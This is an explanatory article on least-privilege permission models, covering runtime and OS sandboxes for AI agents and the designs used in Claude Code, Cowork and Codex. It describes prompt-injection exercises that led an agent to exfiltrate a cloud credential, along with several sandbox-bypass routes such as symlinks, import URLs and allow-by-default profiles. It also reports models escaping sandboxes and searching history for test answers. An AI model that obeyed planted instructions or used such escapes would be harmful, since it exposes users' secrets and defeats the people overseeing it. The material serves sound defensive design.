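# Least-Privilege Permission Models for Sandboxed Code and AI Agent Tool Use

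## Least privilege and why AI agents need it enforced from outside

Least privilege is the principle that a program gets only the access its task needs. A calculator app, for example, doesn't need camera access. Permission systems apply this principle through a policy, a set of rules on which files, network destinations and functions a program may use. A component called the enforcement point intercepts each action and allows or refuses it under those rules. Often the program also runs in a sandbox, an environment that limits what the code inside it can reach.

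An AI agent is a language model working in a loop. It receives a task, requests an action, reads the result and requests the next action. Each request is a tool call, a structured message that names a function to run and gives its arguments, for example to read a particular file or run a particular command. Ordinary software around the model, known as the harness, carries out the request. The harness is therefore a good place for an enforcement point, while the model is a bad one for reasons that go back to work on shared computers in the 1970s.

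### Three principles from 1975

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) discusses computers that many people use at once, such as airline reservation systems. Nobody knew how to build such a system without flaws, so the paper gives eight design principles that tend to reduce the number and severity of flaws. Permission systems for agents mostly use three of them.

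"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" defines least privilege as having every program and user operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The main benefit is that an accident or error does less damage. People tend to forget that it also makes misuse of a privilege easier to investigate, because fewer programs held that privilege and need to be checked.

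Under fail-safe defaults, a system refuses access unless the policy allows it. This is now usually called default deny, and the list of permitted files, commands or destinations is called an allowlist. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that this makes mistakes easier to notice. A legitimate user who is refused because of an omission from an allowlist complains, whereas an omission from a list of forbidden things lets access through and goes unnoticed in normal use.

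Complete mediation means checking every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder applied this to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, fell short at start-up. *How we contain Claude across products* (Anthropic, 2026) describes several flaws that people reported to the company between mid-2025 and January 2026. Claude Code asked users whether they trusted a project folder before working in it, but while starting up it had already read the project's settings, which could contain commands. Its designers had assumed that nothing in the folder could act before the user answered. Anthropic fixed this by leaving project settings unread until the user had accepted.

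### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

A program can have far too much access without anyone deciding to grant it. On most computers, a program runs under a user's account and can do whatever that account can do. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) call this ambient authority, meaning authority that a program exercises without selecting it. Their example is the Unix function for opening a file, which takes a file name from the calling program but no credential. So when an accountant writes a letter in a text editor, the editor can open the accountant's private keys as easily as the letter.

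This becomes dangerous when a program acts on someone else's requests. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler (the program that translates source code into runnable form) kept usage statistics in a system directory, so staff had given it permission to write there. Customers could also specify a file to receive debugging output, and one specified the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

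The story is useful because the faulty line of code is so hard to find. The compiler could not refuse all file names in the system directory, since someone with legitimate access might want output there. A built-in list of sensitive files would need updating every time staff added one. As Hardy points out, the code was correct when it was written and became wrong when the compiler received its extra permission. From then on, the compiler held both its own authority and the customer's, with no way to specify which one to use for each file.

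Miller and colleagues define a confused deputy in general terms as a program that manages authority from several sources and that someone has manipulated into misusing it. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and authorises its use. A customer who wants debugging output must then supply a capability for the output file, so a customer without one for the billing file cannot have the output written there.

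### What an agent adds

The compiler ran the same code every day, whereas an agent chooses its actions at run time from a request in ordinary language. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares agents with phone apps. An app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can declare the permissions it needs and a reviewer can check them against the code. An agent's needs can change with each request. Suppose a user asks an agent to comment on issue 745 on GitLab, a code-hosting site. The only access the agent needs in the user's account is to open that page and write in one comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the right set of permissions changes, and the material a system might use to work out the new set includes text that strangers wrote on the page.

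The second difference is that text an agent reads as data can contain instructions meant to redirect it, which is called prompt injection. Direct injection puts the instructions in the user's own prompt, while indirect injection puts them in something the agent retrieves while working. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) lists many such places for coding agents: README files (a project's introductory notes), issue descriptions, code comments, package metadata, web pages and the output of tools. An attacker who can write to any of these doesn't need access to the agent.

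Security engineers have met similar problems before. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, trace a family of software flaws to computers that store code and data in the same memory. The best-known relative is SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent it, because a database can receive the command and the user's text separately and never treat the text as a command. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, that language models have no equivalent. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing inside it marks some text as instructions and the rest as data. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and thinks prompt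 injection may well never have a complete fix.

Agents need some of the instructions they find while working, so having the model ignore all of them wouldn't help either. Tool documentation is meant to change what an agent does, and README files legitimately contain installation commands. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish helpful instructions from hostile ones by where they came from and how far they change the task, but current agents have trouble determining an instruction's source.

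Most current agents also inherit a tool's full set of permissions, according to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), for example access to the whole file system when the task concerns a few project files. Prompt injection lets an attacker use those excess permissions, which recreates the problem with Hardy's compiler. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) makes the same comparison, because a coding agent takes instructions from both the person who installed it and whichever file or tool description it retrieved last.

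### Why a prompt cannot enforce a rule

A developer can write "never read credential files" into an agent's instructions. This is worth doing and usually works, but it only makes the agent less likely to read those files. The agent still has access to them.

Anthropic reported in May 2026 that on one benchmark for prompt injection, attacks on its model Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt. With 100 attempts, each adapted to the results of earlier ones, the success rate was around 5 to 6%. These rates are good for a model but would be alarming for an enforcement point, since an attacker can keep trying. Christodorescu and colleagues draw a comparison with memory protection, the hardware feature that stops a processor from running data as code, and argue that nobody would build on a version that worked only with some probability. Saltzer and Schroeder similarly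 remarked in 1975 that safeguards against mistakes have little value as protection if a user can deliberately bypass them.

In an exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher sent an employee a friendly email with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt read like routine setup work, but one step told the agent to read a cloud credential file and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 tries. Defences built around the user's intentions had nothing to detect because the instruction came from the user, and Anthropic says a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. In Anthropic's view, blocking egress (network traffic leaving the sandbox) and restricting file access to keep the credentials out of reach would have stopped the leak.

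Neither of those depends on the agent's cooperation, which is what enforcement from outside means. The test environments in *Permission Denied* (2026), a study of coding agents under restrictions, work this way. The operating system applies each restriction, and any program the agent starts inherits it, so launching another program does not get around it. Before each run, probes check that every restriction is active, and the run does not begin if one is missing.

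Outside enforcement takes little account of what an action means. A file rule, for example, cannot distinguish a good edit from a bad one. Anthropic therefore also relies on the model itself, and does so more where no hard boundary is available. David C passes on a rule of thumb from the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista for deciding how hard the boundary should be: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. An agent reading email from a stranger, for instance, would have only the stranger's privileges.

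### Where the harm comes from

Attackers are only part of the problem. Anthropic sorts the risks of agents into three sources.

User misuse means directing an agent to do something harmful, through malice or carelessness. A careless user might, for example, tell the agent to run a destructive command they don't understand or to get around a check they find annoying.

Model misbehaviour means harmful actions that nobody asked for. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task, and search a project's history for the answers to a coding test. More capable models do not clearly solve this problem. They misread situations less often, but they are also better at reaching a goal in ways that nobody thought to forbid.

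External attackers work through tools, files or the network. Their methods include prompt injection and conventional attacks on the software that runs the agent.

The three cases can overlap. In the February test, a well-meaning employee passed along an outsider's instructions. Limiting access helps without anyone having to work out which case applies. If a credential never enters the sandbox, no careless user, overeager model or attacker can send it anywhere.

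### A failing test and a planted note

A small example illustrates most of the difficulties. A developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The agent may need the repository (the project's files and their history), the test runner, and a package registry, which is a public server from which projects download the libraries they depend on. The same machine holds a cloud credential file unrelated to the test, and an attacker has planted text in the repository addressed to any agent that reads it.

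If the agent runs with the developer's ambient authority, it can read the credential file by naming it and send the contents to any server. Any of the three sources of harm can lead to this. The developer might paste in a bad prompt. The agent might decide by itself that the test needs cloud access and look for a key. Or it might follow the planted text.

Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, ran an experiment very close to this one. They gave coding agents five small Python projects, each with one bug and a failing test, and planted instructions in five kinds of place, including the README file, a source comment and the test output. The instructions asked for something plausible that the repair did not need, such as running a project script or writing to a project file. A coordinating agent delegated work to others, which ran the tests, edited the source and verified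 the result. The researchers varied what limited the agents and ran each arrangement 75 times.

| What limited the agents | Planted action carried out | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ambient authority) | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| A fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One allowlist for the task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
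| A separate allowlist for each agent | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The list of forbidden actions made almost no difference because it named familiar dangers, such as deleting everything or opening key files, while the planted requests looked like ordinary project work. These measurements support Saltzer and Schroeder's case for default deny. The shared allowlist did better, but it had to permit writing to source files because the repair required it, so the agent that only ran tests could write to them too. With separate allowlists, that agent had no write access.

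Even in the last arrangement, the model proposed the planted action in 34 of the 75 runs, and the check outside the model blocked it in all but three of those. The experiment was small, with one model, short repairs and three trials of each combination. The extra time came at least partly from agents repeating requests after a refusal. Bouras and colleagues also warn that permission to run the tests lets an agent run whatever code they load, so checks on tool calls still need an operating-system sandbox underneath them.

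### Three questions about an action

An enforcement point decides whether to permit an action by comparing it with the policy. For the failing test, a policy might allow reading the repository, running the test command and contacting the registry. The credential file is not on the list, so the enforcement point denies access to it, whatever reason the agent gives.

A freshness gate is a check that refuses an action when the trust state behind its permission is too old or has been superseded. Every permission rests on some trust state, such as approvals, the status of credentials, the version of the policy, or the results of security checks. Suppose a security team approves a library in the morning and withdraws the approval at noon after learning of tampering. An enforcement point that relies on the stored approval will still let the agent install the library at one o'clock. Saltzer and Schroeder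 already distrusted stored authorization results and wanted them updated whenever authority changed. They also saw that revoking a permission is awkward while somebody is using the access, because cutting a user off at once can disrupt the work and waiting can expose the data. An agent's permission can also outlast its purpose. *Lingering Authority* (2026) concerns access that was justified for one step of a coding task but remains available afterward.

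Actions that are each acceptable alone can be harmful in sequence. Suppose the repository contains real customer records, copied in as test data. An agent that may read everything in the repository and send requests to the registry can carry those records out of the machine. Bouras and colleagues concede that their system does not prevent this, since a permitted read followed by a permitted write can still move data. Catching it requires a trajectory gate, which judges the next action in light of the trajectory, the ordered record of what the agent has done so far in the task.

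This idea is also old. Saltzer and Schroeder called it "putting strings on information", and their example was a tax adviser who may see a client's income but may not pass it on to a company that compiles mailing lists. ADEPT, a system of their time, tracked the classification of everything a program had read and gave any file the program then wrote the highest of those classifications. They described such systems as rare and the mechanisms as incomplete.

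## Permissions inside a language runtime: Deno, Node.js and WebAssembly

A language runtime is the software that runs programs written in a particular language and supplies the functions they use to open files, contact servers and start other programs. It is a natural place to enforce permissions because a check inside the file-opening function covers every program that calls it.

Node.js and Deno both run JavaScript outside the browser. A Node.js program can normally do anything the user's account can, and so can every library it loads. *Secure by Default?* (Theobald, 2026) describes Deno as a second attempt by Node.js co-founder Ryan Dahl, who released it in 2020 with this access denied by default.

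### A file read and a network request in Deno

According to Deno's *Security and permissions*, a program starts with no access to files, the network, environment variables (settings it inherits at startup, often including keys) or subprocesses (other programs it launches). Whoever starts the program grants access with flags. For example, `--allow-read=./data` lets it read only the `data` folder, while `--allow-read` alone lets it read anything the account can read. `--deny-*` flags override `--allow-*` flags.

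Suppose a program calls `Deno.readTextFile("./data/prices.txt")`. JavaScript code cannot access the disk directly, so the call goes to a layer around the JavaScript engine, which compares the path with the flags. *Welcome to Jurassic Park* (AlHamdan and Staicu, 2025) examines this layer in detail. If an allowed folder contains the file and no deny rule covers it, Deno reads the file and returns the text. If no flag covers the path and the program is running in a terminal, Deno pauses and asks the user. Otherwise, the call fails with a `NotCapable` error, which the program can catch to continue without the file.

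Deno checks a network request the same way, but by host instead of path. According to Deno's *Permissions*, a grant for `example.com` does not cover its subdomains, and it can specify a port. If the host is on the list, Deno sends the request and returns the response. The flag does not limit what the request contains.

An organisation can also replace the flags with a permission broker, a separate process that receives every permission check (for example, "read" and a path) and returns allow or deny. If Deno loses contact with the broker, it ends the program immediately, so a broker failure doesn't grant access.

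### The failing test as a set of flags

In the example of the failing test, suppose the tests start from a script called `run_tests.ts`, save a report in a folder called `test-results`, and ask the package registry for version information. A developer in a hurry might have the harness run them like this:

```sh
deno run --allow-read --allow-write --allow-net --allow-run run_tests.ts
```

Most of these flags correspond to a real need, but each one grants a whole category. Any code in the test run can read the developer's cloud credential file and send it to any server. `--allow-run` is the worst of them, because a program that the tests launch does not inherit Deno's restrictions. A narrower version would be:

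```sh
deno run --no-prompt --allow-read=./ --allow-write=./test-results \
  --allow-net=registry.npmjs.org run_tests.ts
```

Deno now returns an error if the code tries to open the credential file in the developer's home folder or send a request to an attacker's server. The `--no-prompt` flag makes Deno refuse access that hasn't been granted instead of asking for permission, which suits an agent working unattended. If the repository contains secrets in a `.env` file, `--deny-read=./.env` prevents the code from reading it.

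Deno itself downloads the libraries that a program names in ordinary import statements, without needing a network grant. If the tests use the registry only for these downloads, the developer can drop `--allow-net`.

These flags restrict the test run, not the agent. The agent edits source files through the harness, which needs its own rules. The harness also has to set the test command in advance, because an agent that can write its own commands can replace all the flags with `-A`, which grants all permissions.

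Developers have rarely used narrow grants. AlHamdan and Staicu collected 5,400 packages from Deno's main registry in November 2022 and found that 1,123 documented the permissions they needed. Only 53 of those used narrow ones. They attribute this to the awkwardness of typing a long list of flags for every run. Deno now lets a project store its permissions in a configuration file and can log every permission a program uses, which gives developers a starting point for the list.

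### Node.js and the seat belt

Node.js has since added a permission system, which developers turn on with `--permission`. It blocks file access, subprocesses, native add-ons (compiled machine code that a program loads) and several other features unless further flags allow them. Node.js' *Permissions* for version 26 includes network access in that list. The corresponding sentence for version 24 lists a flag for native add-ons but none for the network, so anyone on an older version should check for the network restriction before relying on it. The version 26 example configuration file lists particular folders for reading and writing but sets network access to "true", which is coarser than Deno's list of hosts.

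The two systems differ more in their purpose. The Node.js developers call theirs a "seat belt" that keeps trusted code from accessing resources by accident. They don't promise protection against malicious code, because Node.js trusts any code it is asked to run. The documented gaps follow from this. The file checks cover the main file module but not every other way to access the disk, such as the built-in database module. Operations on files that are already open can bypass the checks. A restricted program can also interfere with other Node.js programs under the same account, which the developers leave to the operating system to prevent.

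In the failing-test example, the Node.js permission system helps when the model goes beyond its task and opens the wrong folder, but it offers much less protection against an attacker who planted an instruction and intends the resulting code to escape its restrictions.

Node.js permission rules can also be broader than they look, because Node.js ignores anything after an asterisk. A rule for `/home/*.js` therefore permits access to much more than JavaScript files. An audit mode reports what Node.js would have refused without refusing it, which helps developers find out what permissions a program needs.

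A program can give up a permission partway through a run, for instance after reading its configuration. This affects only later checks, so a file or connection that is already open stays open, and the program has to close it separately. This is the same difficulty that Saltzer and Schroeder described with revoking access while somebody is using it.

### WebAssembly starts with nothing

WebAssembly is a portable format for compiled programs, which run inside a host such as a browser or a server application. Deno and Node.js have a full set of powerful functions and put checks in front of them, whereas a WebAssembly program, called a module, starts with none. The module must list every outside function it calls, and the host decides which to supply when the module starts. *Certified Purity for Cognitive Workflow Executors* (McCann, 2026) explains that the module cannot call any other outside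 function and therefore has no ambient authority.

The WebAssembly System Interface, or WASI, is a standard set of these functions for files, clocks and other services. The host opens chosen directories and gives the module a handle for each one. To open a file, the module passes a handle and a path inside that directory. A module whose only handle is for the repository cannot open the credential file just by naming it, the way an ordinary program could. These handles are close to the capabilities Hardy proposed.

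McCann, of the company Mashin, applies the idea to AI workflows. Each step of a workflow may only return a description of an action, such as a web request, and a separate component checks the description and carries out the action. An earlier design, which ran on the Erlang virtual machine, enforced this by inspecting which modules a step imported. McCann lists five ways a hostile author could get around that inspection, including native libraries and code assembled at run time. Compiling the steps to WebAssembly and giving them only a short list of harmless functions closes all five, because the steps have no access to the dangerous functions. Checking a step before it ran took about 40 microseconds in tests on four steps.

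A WebAssembly module's permissions depend on what the host supplies. A module that receives a function for running any shell command can do anything the shell can.

### What gets past the checks

AlHamdan and Staicu found several places where Deno's rules permitted more than a user would expect. For example, a program without network permission could leak data through an import by putting the data in the address of the module it requested. Deno's designers had assumed that loading code was harmless and that only running it needed permission. The finding led to a security advisory, and Deno now restricts imports to a short list of trusted hosts unless the user adds others.

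Symbolic links, files that point to another location on the disk, caused a similar problem. Deno checked the link's location but not its target, so a link inside an allowed folder could give a program access to files outside it. Deno now requires extra permissions to follow links to sensitive system locations and to create new links. It still lets a program follow an existing link to an ordinary file outside the allowed folder, and Node.js has the same limitation. The narrow flags for the failing test therefore protect the credential file only if the repository contains no such link.

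A more basic limit is that Deno's permissions can't control what subprocesses and native code do. A native library can make requests directly to the operating system. A subprocess is a separate program that never calls Deno's functions, so only the operating system can confine it. Deno's developers advise treating permission for either one as equivalent to granting everything. Permitting only a single named program reduces the risk, unless the code can also write to the folder that holds that program and replace it. AlHamdan and Staicu found calls that launch subprocesses in 532 of the 5,400 packages, and in 2,713 when they included each package's dependencies (the other packages it relies on).

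Grants also usually cover the whole process. In Deno, all code on the same thread has the same permissions, so a library that formats dates can read the repository and contact the registry just as the tests can. *NodeShield* (Cornelissen and Balliu, 2025) cites research which found that using a Node.js package means trusting, on average, 79 other packages from 40 maintainers. A Deno developer can move risky code into a worker, a separate thread with fewer permissions, but has to decide in advance which code is risky.

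### Permissions for each package

The obvious response is to give every package its own permissions. *Containing Malicious Package Updates in npm with a Lightweight Permission System* (Ferreira, Jia and colleagues, 2021) proposes that developers accept a package's permissions when they install it and again whenever an update changes them. An update that requests network access for a date library would then stand out.

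NodeShield applies this approach to Node.js without modifying the runtime. It sorts sensitive functions into seven groups, including file access, network access, running commands and loading native code. It keeps a list of the groups each package may use, and wraps every source file so that its code can access only the permitted functions and import only the packages it has declared.

Cornelissen and Balliu tested NodeShield on 67 samples of real malware from 46 packages, and it could stop 66. For updates that had turned malicious, they used the permissions from the last good version. The one attack it missed was in node-ipc, whose good version already used files and the network, so the attack needed no new permissions. Packages that were malicious from the start had no good version to take permissions from, and some of the successes there depend on a developer reviewing the permissions NodeShield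 inferred from the code and granting fewer.

The sample also omits most attacks that occur during installation. Of the malicious packages that Cornelissen and Balliu could classify and use, 1,594 attacked during installation and only 41 while the program was running. They tested five of the 1,594 and recommend other tools for installation scripts. Deno avoids some of this risk because it doesn't run npm packages' installation scripts unless the user allows it.

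NodeShield added less than a millisecond to server responses, but it increased memory use by 43% to 251% and the running time of short command-line programs by 32% to 434%. On 24 harmless applications, it raised 18 false alarms and correctly allowed 387 accesses.

*GoLeash* (Cesarano, Monperrus and Natella, 2025) restricts what each package in a Go program can do. This is harder in Go because the language combines a program and all its packages into a single file, so a request to the operating system doesn't show which package made it. GoLeash records each request to the Linux kernel together with the chain of functions that led to it, and attributes the request to the nearest function that isn't part of Go's own library. It first builds an allowlist for each package while the program does normal work. It then checks every later request against that list, and logs a violation or ends the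 program if the request isn't allowed.

No public collection of malicious Go packages existed, so the researchers modelled five malicious behaviours on attacks in other languages. They inserted each behaviour into every active package of five large Go projects, one at a time, producing 3,265 infected versions. For comparison, they merged each project's allowlists into a single policy for the whole application.

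| Inserted behaviour | Detected by one policy for the application | Detected by GoLeash |
|---|---|---|
| Running disguised commands | 100% | 100% |
| Sending system settings to a server | 0% | 98–100% |
| Stealing data from other applications | 100% in three projects, 0% in two | 100% |
| Loading a library into the program | 0% | 87–99% |
| Bringing in malicious files | 0% | 96–100% |

Averaged over projects and behaviours, GoLeash detected 98% of attacks and the single policy 32%. The single policy's detections were partly luck, since they came from an unusual request to change resource limits that the original applications never made. However, the comparison is somewhat unfair to process-wide permissions, because both policies recorded kinds of operation, such as connecting to a server, rather than particular hosts or files. A process-wide list of permitted hosts, like the one in the narrow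 Deno command, could have blocked some of the attacks that the single policy missed.

GoLeash increased processor time per request by 1.3% to 5.1%. It raised no false alarms, but the researchers built and tested the allowlists with the same workload, so this is little evidence of how it would handle a rarely used feature. GoLeash may also detect a harmful request without preventing it, because it analyses requests outside the kernel after recording them, and the request may already have gone through by the time the program ends.

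Giving each package separate permissions reintroduces the confused deputy problem on a small scale, because a package without network access can call one that has it. NodeShield enforces each package's own permissions but relies on the developer to catch this problem by reviewing the combined permissions of the package and all its dependencies, which it displays. GoLeash checks the whole chain of callers while the program runs and flags an unfamiliar chain that reaches the network, even if the last package in it is allowed network access.

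### Code that a model has just written

NodeShield and GoLeash work best with a known-good earlier version of the code or a record of its normal behaviour, and a script that a language model has just written has neither. Inferring permissions from the script itself would grant whatever it does, including anything the model added because of instructions planted in its input. The permissions therefore have to come from the task, before the script is written.

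If they do, a runtime can contain many ordinary mistakes with little overhead. A script that tries to open the wrong path or search for a key gets an error that names the missing permission, and the agent can read the error and try something else. But the runtime doesn't check whether the code is any good, so a test that the agent has rewritten to always pass will run without extra permissions.

Deno lets a program run text as code with the program's own permissions. If a harness written in Deno did this with a model's output, the output could use everything the harness can, perhaps including the API key for the model. Running the output in a worker or a separate process with fewer permissions avoids this.

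For untrusted code, Deno's developers recommend combining narrow permissions, a restricted worker, the operating system's sandboxing and a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system). In 2026 Deno introduced a separate product, Deno Sandbox, after noticing that customers were running model-written code immediately and without review, often with real keys and network access. Deno Sandbox runs the code in a short-lived virtual machine and limits outgoing traffic, according to Deno's *Security*. The real keys stay outside the virtual machine, and Deno adds them only to requests to an approved host.

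## Confining files and processes with the operating system

A program can open a file, contact a server or start another program only by making a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The subprocesses and native code that bypass the checks in Deno and Node.js must also make system calls, so a check in the kernel covers everything an agent runs, in any language.

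The kernel can also apply one policy to a process (a running program) and all its descendants. When an agent runs a test command, the harness starts a shell, the shell starts the test runner, and the test runner may start other programs. If the harness restricts the shell, the kernel applies the same restrictions to the test runner and any programs it starts.

### Restricting a process on Linux

Seccomp is a Linux feature that filters system calls. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, a process gives the kernel a small filter program, which the kernel then runs on every system call the process makes. The filter receives the number that identifies the call and the call's arguments. It can allow the call, return an error, end the process or pass the decision to a supervising program. If several filters apply, the kernel uses the strictest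 result.

Seccomp can stop a program from opening network connections, but it can't allow access to the repository while blocking the credential file. When a program opens a file, it passes the kernel the memory address where the file's name is stored, and a filter cannot read what is at that address. The kernel's developers chose this limit on purpose, because another part of the program might change the name after the filter checked it and before the kernel used it. The documentation states that "System call filtering isn't a sandbox". Filtering is meant to reduce how much kernel code a program can reach, since any of that code may contain a bug.

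Landlock controls access to particular folders. Any process can use it to restrict itself, without administrator rights (Salaün, *Landlock*, 2026). The process first lists the kinds of action to control, such as reading, writing or deleting files. The kernel then refuses those actions except in folders where a rule permits them. The process can add restrictions later but can never remove one, and its child processes inherit them all.

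Landlock denies by default only the kinds of action on that list and allows everything else, so that a kernel update introducing a new kind of restriction doesn't break working programs. Older kernels support fewer restrictions, and Salaün recommends applying whichever ones the kernel has. That is sensible for a program guarding against its own bugs, but a harness that depends on a particular rule should check that the kernel can enforce it. Landlock's network rules specify ports rather than hosts, so allowing the standard HTTPS port allows connections to practically every website.

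Bubblewrap takes a different approach and changes what a program can see. It is a small Linux tool that starts a program with an empty view of the disk, then adds only the folders listed in its arguments, each one read-only or writable. It can also hide other processes and replace the network with a private one that leads nowhere. A simplified command for the failing test might be:

```sh
bwrap --proc /proc --dev /dev --ro-bind /usr /usr --symlink usr/lib64 /lib64 \
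  --bind "$PWD" /repo --chdir /repo \
  --unshare-net --unshare-pid --new-session \
  /usr/bin/deno run -A run_tests.ts
```

Even with Deno's `-A` flag, the tests can't read the developer's credential file, because the home folder doesn't exist inside the sandbox. They can't contact the package registry either. Allowing only certain destinations requires a proxy outside the sandbox.

Bubblewrap's developers stress that its protection depends entirely on the arguments passed to it, and that anything added to the sandbox could become a way out. Sockets need particular care because they connect the sandbox to other running programs. If a sandboxed program can ask a service to start programs outside the sandbox, the service becomes a confused deputy, using its own permissions to do what the sandboxed program can't.

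Linux developers disagree about which approach is better. Salaün points out that namespaces, the kernel feature behind bubblewrap, were never designed for access control and are complex enough to cause security problems themselves. Recent versions of Ubuntu restrict them, so bubblewrap may need an exception there. One of bubblewrap's developers considers lists of permitted paths a bad idea because users can manipulate paths in many ways. Landlock partly avoids this problem by attaching each rule to a folder that the program has already opened, rather than to the folder's name.

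### Seatbelt, and why starting from "allow" fails

On macOS, the equivalent is Seatbelt. The harness starts a command with a profile, which is a set of rules about files, the network and system services. The operating system applies the profile to the command and its descendants. The rules on system services matter because macOS programs do much of their work by sending messages to background services. In the code editor Zed, for example, sandboxed commands can reach only the services that developer tools need. Zed's *Sandboxing* lists some of the blocked services, including those that launch programs, read the clipboard or record audio.

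A sandbox profile can deny everything by default and list exceptions, or allow everything by default and block what seems dangerous. Allowing by default keeps more tools working at first, but whoever writes the profile must then identify every service, type of disk and way of launching a program that could lead out of the sandbox, and check again whenever the operating system gains a feature. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes an allow-by-default profile in Google's coding tool Antigravity that left available some macOS features through which code could run outside the sandbox.

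Such gaps are more likely to matter with an agent, since it can keep trying and combine features in ways the profile's author didn't foresee. A profile that denies by default blocks a new feature until somebody allows it, though some tools may break in the meantime.

### Putting another kernel in between

Seccomp, Landlock, bubblewrap and Seatbelt all let the program call the kernel of the host (the computer that runs the sandbox) directly. A bug in any system call that the policy permits could give an attacker control of the whole machine. gVisor and virtual machines reduce this risk by putting a second kernel between the program and the host.

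In gVisor, the second kernel is an ordinary program called the Sentry. gVisor's *Security Model* explains that the Sentry carries out each system call with its own code and never passes one straight to the host. It still needs the host for some work, such as fetching data from a disk, but can make only a restricted set of system calls to the host. A separate process, the Gofer, manages the container's files and gives the Sentry access to them. An attacker who took over the Sentry would therefore still need a flaw in the few host calls it can make. Some programs run more slowly in gVisor, and others fail because the Sentry lacks a Linux feature they use.

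In a virtual machine, the second kernel belongs to the guest, the operating system that runs inside. Programs make their system calls to this kernel, which reaches the outside world only through simulated devices such as disks and network cards. The hypervisor, software on the host, keeps the guest separate, so a program that takes over the guest's kernel is still inside the virtual machine.

gVisor's developers argue that whether virtual machines are more secure than gVisor depends on what each one exposes to the sandboxed code. The code that simulates a device for a virtual machine can be more complex than a system call, and its bugs are just as serious. gVisor provides little protection against side channels, which leak one program's secrets to another through effects on shared hardware, and virtual machines can be vulnerable to them too.

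| Mechanism | What it controls | What enforces it | What users must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seccomp | System calls, by number and simple arguments | Host kernel | The kernel and the filter |
| Landlock | Chosen file actions by folder, and network use by port | Host kernel | The kernel, including its support for each rule |
| Bubblewrap | Which files, processes and networks exist for the program | Host kernel | The kernel, the arguments, and every folder or socket added |
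| Seatbelt | Files, network and system services | macOS | macOS, the profile and every permitted service |
| gVisor | All system calls | The Sentry, with the Gofer for files | The Sentry, the Gofer and the host kernel |
| Virtual machine | All contact between the guest and the host | The hypervisor | The hypervisor, the simulated devices and anything shared with the host |

### Anthropic's three designs

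Anthropic chose a different level of separation for each of three products, based partly on how well the typical user can judge what the agent is doing.

In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, with files that last for one session. The code cannot access the user's computer, which limits both the damage it can do and the work it can help with. The sandbox is mainly meant to protect Anthropic's systems and isolate customers from one another.

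Claude Code runs on a developer's own machine and needs access to real files and a real shell. At first, it could read freely but needed the user's approval for each write, command and network connection. Anthropic later added a sandbox, built on Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, mainly to reduce the number of prompts. A sandboxed command can write to the project folder and a temporary folder, and it needs approval to reach a new network destination.

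As of October 2026, this sandbox is off until the user enables it, and Anthropic describes several ways around it, provided for convenience. It covers only shell commands and the processes they start. Claude's built-in file tools follow separate permission rules. Hooks (commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points) and local MCP servers (programs that supply an agent with extra tools through the Model Context Protocol) have the user's full access. A sandbox rule that blocks reading the credential file therefore doesn't stop Claude's own file-reading tool. A permission rule against reading the file blocks both that tool and sandboxed shell commands. Without the sandbox, such a rule doesn't stop a shell command from printing the file, according to UT Austin's course slides, *Permissions and sandboxing*.

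When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude Code can ask to run it outside. If the user has a standing rule that allows the command, the retry runs without asking the user. Anthropic concedes that a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user can also lead Claude Code to run a command without the sandbox. A setting turns these retries off.

Claude Cowork is for general office work, and Anthropic doesn't expect its users to read shell commands. It runs code in a virtual machine that contains the folder the user selected and a settings folder, but nothing else from the host's disk. Login credentials stay in the host's password store. In the original version, the entire agent ran inside the virtual machine, and no program outside it could grant an exception. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working. Anthropic moved the agent's main loop outside and kept running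 code inside, so that Claude could still respond and help with the fault.

Anthropic judges the effect on security minimal because the virtual machine still confines any code the agent runs. It also moved local MCP servers outside the virtual machine, since some have to work with other programs on the host. The virtual machine no longer confines those servers, so administrators have to decide which to trust, as they would with any other software. The separation also hides the agent's activity from a company's security software.

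Anthropic reports that the hypervisor, seccomp and gVisor have all been dependable, and that the failures were in parts it had built itself, such as a proxy that let data leave through an approved destination. This is one company's experience, and there may be escapes nobody has found yet. It is still a good reason to use established components where they exist, because far more people have tried to break them.

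### Codex's defaults

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has its sandbox on by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, if a version control tool such as Git records a project's history, Codex can by default edit files and run commands in the project folder without asking. It needs approval to edit files elsewhere or run a command that uses the network. For a folder without version control, where a bad edit is harder to undo, Codex recommends read-only access.

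According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, the limits apply to commands as well as to Codex's built-in file operations, so they cover more than Claude Code's. Codex uses Seatbelt on macOS, and bubblewrap with seccomp on Linux.

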